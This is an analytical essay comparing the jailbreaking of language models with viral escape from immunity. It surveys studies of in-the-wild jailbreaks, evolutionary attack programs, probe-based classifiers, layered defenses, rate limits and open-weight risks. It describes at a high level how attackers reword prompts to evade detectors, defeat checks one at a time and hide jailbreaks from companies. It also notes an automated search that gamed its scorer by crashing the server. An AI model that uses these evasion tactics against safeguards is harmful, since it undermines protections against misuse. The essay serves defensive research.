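When the same jailbreaks were tested on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the 11 largest families of jailbreak succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November 6 version. Requests without a jailbreak, many of them mild ones such as requests for legal or financial advice, succeeded about 41% of the time on all three. So the November update stopped most of these jailbreaks without making the model stricter about the questions themselves. The new version also refused to do simple arithmetic when a known jailbreak came with the question,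 which suggests that the safeguard was detecting the wording of the jailbreak.

A safeguard with a target like that should be easy to escape, and light automatic rewording was enough to do it. Rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and fewer than ten attempts usually produced a version that beat the original. Influenza is similar in that a small change at one site can undo much of the protection against it. But the researchers did the rewording themselves, and their data end a few weeks after the update, so we can't tell whether people on the forums did the same.

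Attackers may not have needed to invent new jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller, less popular families, and three of these still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version. If those three were older than the update, as most of the collection was, attackers only had to switch to them, much as types of pneumococcus that the vaccine didn't cover replaced the types in the vaccine.

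Selection among jailbreaks also appears to have been weak in the forum data. Large families spread across seven sources on average and lasted 208 days, compared with two sources and 42 days for small ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the jailbreaks that work. Yet on the March version, the large families succeeded only slightly more often than the sample from the small ones (68.5% versus 64.4%). If popularity depends so little on success, copying won't improve attacks quickly.

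They also suggest that patching may explain why the oldest family stopped spreading after October 2023. The dates don't fit well, because the June version had barely reduced the success of the large families and the November version wasn't out yet. People may have moved on to newer jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues, who tracked 76 jailbreaks from one website, likewise attribute the turnover to companies training their models against known attacks. But they assumed that half of all users pick whichever jailbreak is gaining votes fastest, so they can't use their data to separate the effect of patching from that of fashion.

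*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) most directly challenges the idea of an arms race. The researchers gathered more than two million conversations, compared samples of jailbreaks and ordinary chats on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and how far the text compresses, and found almost no difference. In WildChat, the only collection that covered a long enough period to show trends, users' messages stayed about equally complex and equally toxic over time. The chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to a model update. They conclude that people are stuck at a certain level of sophistication while defenses keep improving.

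Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak when both the user's message and the reply score as toxic. An exchange of insults counts, but a polite, well-disguised request for dangerous instructions doesn't. We would expect attackers to respond to defenses by disguising their requests better, and this measure misses many disguised requests. The study is better evidence about ordinary users, who evidently didn't respond to a stricter chatbot by writing more elaborate messages.

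Creo and colleagues warn that academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks, and that ordinary users could copy a published one before defenders adapt. If so, a defense could lead to attacks indirectly, by giving researchers a reason to publish new jailbreaks.

Later data are more limited. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts made up to November 2025 on the largest ChatGPT forum. Topics related to jailbreaking and content policy often peaked either in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. But the share of posts on a topic reflects what people find worth posting, and Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claims. Serious jailbreakers may also have moved to specialized forums.

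By 2025, most jailbreaks shared in online communities failed. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports success rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. We can't compare these figures directly with the 68.5% from 2023, because the models and tests were different. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that the public keeps pace with every new defense.

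None of these studies isolates representation-level defenses. Much of the data is from 2023, before circuit breakers existed, and outsiders often don't know which safeguards a commercial chatbot had at a given time. A company could test the effect of a probe by switching it on for a random half of its users and comparing the attacks each half sends over the following months. People would share jailbreaks across the two halves, which would blur the result, but the experiment would still provide far better evidence than a list of dates.

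### Attack programs that evolve

Some attackers now deliberately use evolution to develop attacks. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the general procedure. A program scores a population of candidate attacks, alters or combines the better ones to produce new candidates, and keeps the best of the old and new. This needs only a score for each reply, so it works without access to the model's weights. It can also preserve different kinds of attacks, such as some that succeed often and others that are harder to detect. Defenders can use the same procedure to improve their safeguards, and some projects evolve attacks and defenses together.

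*RedDarwin* applies this to whole attack methods. Ma and colleagues turned 47 published methods into programs and had an AI agent revise them, combine them and write new ones, keeping a new program only if it did better than the programs they compared it with. Revision improved 44 of the 47, and the average success rate rose from 18.8% to 47.3% on 50 harmful requests and four models. Parts of failed attacks were often useful when combined with others. The system therefore gives priority to parent programs whose earlier offspring did well, even if the parents themselves are mediocre.

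Their results also offer a test of the second condition, because they tried the best programs on three models that had played no part in the evolution:

| | Best original programs | Best evolved programs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models used during evolution | 39% | 85% | 46 points |
| Three models not used | 38% | 65% | 27 points |

About three-fifths of the gain carried over to the new models, so most of the improvement was general and at most two-fifths was specific to the four models the attacks evolved against. Some of that two-fifths may come from choosing the programs that had done best on those four models. A few programs were extremely specialized. One averaged 96.5% during evolution but only 12% on one of the new models.

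These systems use feedback to guide their changes, whereas a virus mutates blindly. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites part of an attack program, runs it, and keeps or undoes the change depending on the score. The agent also receives the judges' explanations and a breakdown of results by target, so it can propose changes that address particular failures.

Directing the search for attacks speeds it up but may not uncover new weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared jailbreaks that experts had assembled with random combinations from the same pool of components. The experts' jailbreaks did better against every model, but on the two most vulnerable models, both approaches succeeded and failed in nearly the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. The experts had mostly found the same weak points as the random search and exploited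 them better. However, neither approach could use components outside the shared pool, which limits what the comparison can show.

AI agents have made this work much faster. In *Claudini*, researchers gave 25 published methods 100 rounds of automatic tuning each, and an agent beat the best result in its sixth experiment. Ma and colleagues let coding agents choose freely among the evolved programs, with ten queries to the target model per request. GPT-5.6-Sol gave harmful answers to all 50 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 to 92% and Gemini-3.8-Flash to 80%.

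AI agents are still much better at recombining attacks than at inventing them. When the agents in *Claudini* started with one earlier method instead of 33, the best agent's remaining error was about 18 times as high. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to try every published attack, and every combination of published attacks, against a new defense within days. It is less clear that AI has done much to speed up the invention of new kinds of attack.

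### Which predictions from immunology carry over?

The prediction about standing variation holds up well, because attackers first turn to existing attacks when a defense covers only some of the possible ones. Crescendo is the best example. Cross-resistance also appears, since methods that agents developed on unrelated models worked on a defended one. The November 2023 safeguard showed that the rule about single targets holds too: a defense with only one target gives short-lived protection if attackers have an easy way to escape it.

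The formula for when an escape mutant spreads also applies to attacks on models. Just as a specialist variant needs enough immune hosts, an attack tailored to one defense is worth building only if enough systems use that defense, or if one system that uses it is valuable enough. Representation-level defenses could therefore look safer while they are rare than they will once they are common, and the absence of tailored attacks in public use is only weak evidence that they would be hard to build.

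A virus has to change all its targets by chance, so the odds against it multiply. The same is only partly true of attacks on a model with several defenses. Suppose a system has three independent checks, each of which lets through one attack variant in 100. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries. An attacker who can see the result of each check can get past them one at a time, in about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries, as long as solving one doesn't undo another. Public weights let attackers see each check separately and practice without anyone noticing. Even so, the replacement for JBShield held up fairly well, perhaps because an attacker can't deal with its readings one at a time.

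Jailbreaks have no equivalent of reversion. When HIV infects a new host, it often loses escape mutations that weaken it, but a jailbreak takes no effort to store. One that stops working stays in an archive, where it can still be used against a model that lacks the safeguard, or an agent can reuse its parts. A defender therefore can't retire an old protection just because nobody has tested it lately.

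Another difference is that a virus weakened by escape needs a second mutation to recover, whereas an attacker can wait for someone else to build a better model. Zhu and colleagues found that even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning outscored an older model that had not been jailbroken, Sonnet 4.5, on all five of their tests.

People's immune systems differ, which slows the spread of escape mutants, but every copy of a model is the same, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. The defender benefits too, because a company can update every copy of a hosted model at once, while no vaccination campaign can protect everyone in a day. But nobody can push an update to copies that people have already downloaded.

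Attackers, unlike pathogens, can also hide on purpose. Some Discord users asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, so that companies wouldn't notice, and one family of jailbreaks took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. *PrompTrend* found that 43% of community jailbreaks appeared first on Discord, and defenders who monitor only formal collections see them after communities have refined them. The recorded date of an attack's first appearance may therefore be months late, which is another reason to distrust arguments based on dates.

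Finally, a developer can evolve attacks against a model before releasing it, using the same programs that attackers use, and then retrain the model against whatever works. Nobody could fix human immunity in advance this way, even though EVEscape could predict which mutations would help a virus escape. *Claudini* proposes testing against evolved attacks as the minimum standard for evaluating a defense. The developer has full access to the model and doesn't risk having accounts banned, while an outsider attacking a closed model has neither advantage. Once the weights are public, attackers can test their attacks just as well as the developer can, and they can keep improving them after the developer has lost the ability to change the released model.

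## Which designs leave attackers the least room?

Doctors slow the evolution of resistance by attacking several targets at once and by acting while the pathogen population is still small. Differences between people's immune systems slow it further. Developers of language models can use versions of all three, and they can also generate attacks and train models against them before release, which is rarely possible in medicine. But each approach works on language models only under certain conditions.

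### Several independent targets

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and an alarm from either is enough to stop an attack. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the extra detector adds nothing. That is the equivalent of cross-resistance in pathogens. Most real pairs fall somewhere between:

missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

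Here m is the share of attacks each detector misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If m is 0.1 and r is 0.3, then 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of attacks get past both detectors, almost four times as many as if their misses were independent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's system for commercial use, gives some evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. The researchers scored about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers with a linear probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 and with two separate classifiers that read the text. The better text classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the other text classifier's, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the better text classifier with the probe let fewer attacks through than combining it with the other text classifier, and used less compute. The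 researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

These attacks were static. An adaptive attacker will search for inputs that both detectors miss, so a 1% overlap makes the search longer but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

How much a second layer helps can also depend on the attack. Circuit breakers, added on top of refusal training, stopped most single-turn attacks but few Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually over several turns.

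Stacking weak layers doesn't help much either. Each of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked let through at least 71% of the attacks tuned against it. Four independent filters that each let through 71% would together let through 0.71⁴, or about 25%. Filters that process the same text and were trained on similar examples are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be higher.

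An attacker can also combine attacks, using a separate one for each layer of defense. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, did this against Claude and GPT-5. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, UK AISI's automated attack targeted only the classifiers protecting the models, and a basic jailbreak written by a person got past the models' own refusals. The researchers found the refusals much easier to beat than the classifiers, so in this case the refusals added little protection.

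### Probes in commercial systems

By early 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had built probes into safeguards for their commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind Google's probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026) describes a similar probe for Reflection AI's model Beam.

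| System | What the probe reads | False alarms | Testing | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with a text classifier | Prompt and answer | 0.05% of real traffic | About 1,736 hours of human attacks | One serious break |
| Kramár and colleagues, probe alone | Prompt only | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions | Automated attacks | 42% of newly disguised attacks, 2.4% of known jailbreaks |
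| Alfano and colleagues, probe alone | Prompt and answer | 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | Replay of recorded attacks | 0.56% of all attempts, down from 8.27% |

The false alarm rates differ partly because the tasks differ. Few people ask a chatbot about making biological weapons, but programmers often ask about security flaws, and a request to find one can look the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it.

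Anthropic's probe checks every exchange, and a text classifier built from a small Claude model checks only those the probe flags. This saves money because the probe reuses numbers that the model being monitored has already computed. By the paper's estimate, running even a small separate language model takes about 20,000 times as much computation per token as the probe.

However, this arrangement gives up some of the benefit of having two detectors, because the classifier never receives an attack that the probe misses. If each stage independently misses 10% of attacks, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% get through, compared with 10% for a single detector. The solution is to make the probe very sensitive. If it misses only 1%, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 10.9%. Anthropic can use a probe this sensitive because a flag only leads to a closer look. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole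 system flagged only one exchange in 2,000 for refusal.

For the exchanges that reach the classifier, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives a score of 4 and the classifier −2, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. An attacker has to lower the weighted total to get through at this stage.

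Human testers tried to find a single jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to at least six questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and nobody got answers to all eight questions.

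One break in 198,000 attempts is a good result, but it is too little evidence to establish that the probe made the system safer. An earlier version with two text classifiers and no probe had five serious breaks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect 1.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the higher rate of the previous generation, which had 13 breaks in 695,000 attempts, the chance would be 12%. The clearer gain is in efficiency, since the new system needs about an eighth of the computing of the version without a probe, though it refuses slightly more real traffic (0.050% against 0.036%).

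The hours of testing don't cover every kind of attacker either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find jailbreaks that worked across the questions against the version without a probe.

Google's researchers faced a different problem with extremely long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and harmful tokens score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0001. One such probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. It missed 3% of those attacks. But when a probe takes a maximum, a longer prompt offers more chances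 for a false alarm. One variant flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The same probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts from their text, missed 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made each disguise in one attempt, and an attacker that revised its prompts after feedback did not do significantly better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They recommend using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

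The probe for Beam keeps a running memory of the conversation, and its training labels mark which parts of a session are harmful. It caught 93.1% of the harmful parts in test sessions, at a setting that also flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, many of which involved legitimate security work. A large language model reading the text, calibrated the same way, caught 72.7%. At a stricter setting, the probe flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but caught 65% of the harmful parts.

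Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks by an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the company behind circuit breakers. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged by a factor of 15. But the number of harmful goals the attacker could reach at least once without being flagged fell by a factor of less than five, from 77 to 16 out of 88, because it made many attempts at each goal and only one had to get past the probe. The attacker also received no feedback from the probe, and one that did would probably do better.

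### Acting before the attacker can iterate

Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% over 1,000 tries and 2% over 20. A company that closes an account after 20 failed attempts therefore makes a likely success unlikely without improving its detector. In the formula for escape mutants, N × mᵏ, adding independent detectors raises k, while limiting attempts lowers N. A vaccine also lowers N, by acting before the pathogen has multiplied.

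The limit has to apply to each attacker, not just each account. Someone with 50 accounts can make 20 attempts on each, which brings the total back to 1,000. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to work.

UK AISI's automated attack took about 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 to beat the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, at a cost of roughly $330 and $210. More than 3,700 hours of human attacks on Anthropic's classifiers had previously produced only one full success. However, the researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of the 660,000 queries had triggered a flag, and Anthropic had closed each account after 20 flags, the attack would have used up 16,500 accounts. UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because checking each one separately gives little protection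 against this kind of attack.

Limits on attempts make it harder to search for an attack, but they don't stop people from reusing one that has already been found. The finished attack also worked on harmful questions that the search hadn't used, so anyone with a copy could skip the search. A company then has to find and block the attack before it spreads.

Experts now need longer to break the best-protected models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on the later one, where they had to invent a new attack. UK AISI links the improvement to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring, and to faster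 repair of the jailbreaks that testers find. It has still broken every system it has tested.

The protection is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026, UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5. They found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

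The nonprofit FAR.AI measured the same thing in money, using software that recombines known jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. The GPT-5.6 estimate is compatible with UK AISI's results because FAR.AI simulated someone who reuses existing techniques, while UK AISI employs people who develop new ones. Together, the results suggest that good safeguards now stop most opportunists and delay experts by hours.

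### Varying defenses between deployments

A company could imitate the differences between people's immune systems by giving different users different detectors.

Suppose an attacker searches until they find an attack that beats one version of a detector. If a company runs ten identical copies, the attack beats all ten. If the versions differ enough that the attack has only a 10% chance of beating each of the others, it beats 1.9 of the ten on average. A jailbreak posted online would then fail for most of the people who copied it.

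But an attacker can try all ten versions, whereas a virus has to infect whichever host it reaches next. If an attack has a 10% chance of beating any given version, its chance of working on at least one is 10% when the copies are identical and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, when the ten versions are independent. Variation therefore helps when the damage depends on how many people can use a jailbreak. It can make things worse when a single answer is enough to cause a disaster, unless the company can stop attackers from moving between versions.

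Models on the market already differ in how hard they are to break, but this variation does little to help defenders. An attacker who finds Claude too hard to break can switch to Grok, so the difficulty of breaking the weakest capable model matters more than the average difficulty.

Different versions of a probe are easy to produce. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and found that the probes could differ substantially in performance. But probes that read the same layer and learn from the same examples could easily miss the same attacks. Judging by Anthropic's correlations, a company would get more useful variety by mixing probes with text classifiers than by retraining one type of detector. Varied deployments have rarely been tested directly, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic.

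### Training against attacks from inside the loop

Developers can also run an attacker during training and update the defense against whatever it finds. The multi-round contests suggest this helps if the attacker keeps improving. In Qi and colleagues' contest, the guard gained little against unfamiliar attacks when the attacker's pool of strategies stayed the same.

The type of attack a defense is trained against matters as much as the number of rounds. Latent adversarial training exposes models only to small changes in their representations, and human testers still bypassed it on most requests.

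Alfano and colleagues produced training data for the Beam probe with a more realistic attacker, an AI agent that can hold a conversation, respond to refusals and go back to try another approach. Against Beam's existing safeguards, the agent achieved half of 100 harmful goals with 30 queries each, while PAIR, an older automated method, needed 131. The agent's sessions made up about a third of the probe's training conversations. Detection was still improving when the training data reached a million labeled pieces.

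But the agent was attacking Beam, not the probe, so the probe hasn't been through rounds of attack and repair. The probe also did better on the developer's automated attacks than on data from deployment, catching 92.1% versus 72.7% of harmful sessions at the stricter setting. A developer who tested only on its own automated attacks would have overestimated how well the probe works in real use.

Automated attackers can also exploit errors in how their attacks are scored. Kramár and colleagues used an evolutionary program to search for better jailbreaks, but the scoring initially counted a missing response as a success, so the program produced prompts that crashed the server. They fixed the scoring, but found such surprises common enough to recommend starting with small runs and checking results against measures the search isn't optimizing.

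Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of developing a testing method, probably heavily automated, that outperforms the hundreds of people in the company's bounty program combined. If it works, Anthropic could find many attacks before outsiders do.

Training a detector against attacks is different from training the model to satisfy the detector. The second approach can leave the model's answers as harmful as before. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using their probe's scores as a training signal, but they acknowledge that whether the probe would stay reliable when used this way is an open question.

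### Why open-weight models lose most of these protections

Nearly everything above depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe or the text classifier, and nobody can limit their attempts or cut off their access.

Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are released, but UK AISI notes that basic techniques can remove it with few resources. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

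The developer of a downloaded model can't repair it either. In June 2026, after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Claude Fable 5 search for security flaws, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic suspended access for everyone and announced the model's return 18 days later with a new system for detecting jailbreaks. Neither the suspension nor the new system would have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

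A company can add safeguards to an open-weight model that it runs as a service, but they protect only that service. Alfano and colleagues cite cyber monitors that Goodfire built for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's license allows people to modify and distribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so an attacker can use a copy without the monitors.

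Defenses built into the weights, such as circuit breakers and the removal of hazardous knowledge, can obstruct some attacks, as circuit breakers did on the password-locked models. But anyone with the weights can switch off the part that circuit-breaker training added, and fine-tuning can restore much of what some other methods suppress. A developer may do better by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without much loss of useful knowledge, but considers it unclear how precise or effective such filtering can be in practice.

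Protecting hosted models still gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Safeguards on a hosted model can't fully preserve that gap, even if nobody jailbreaks the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarizes research in which fine-tuning open models on harmless answers from protected ones recovered up to 71% of the difference in harmful capability.
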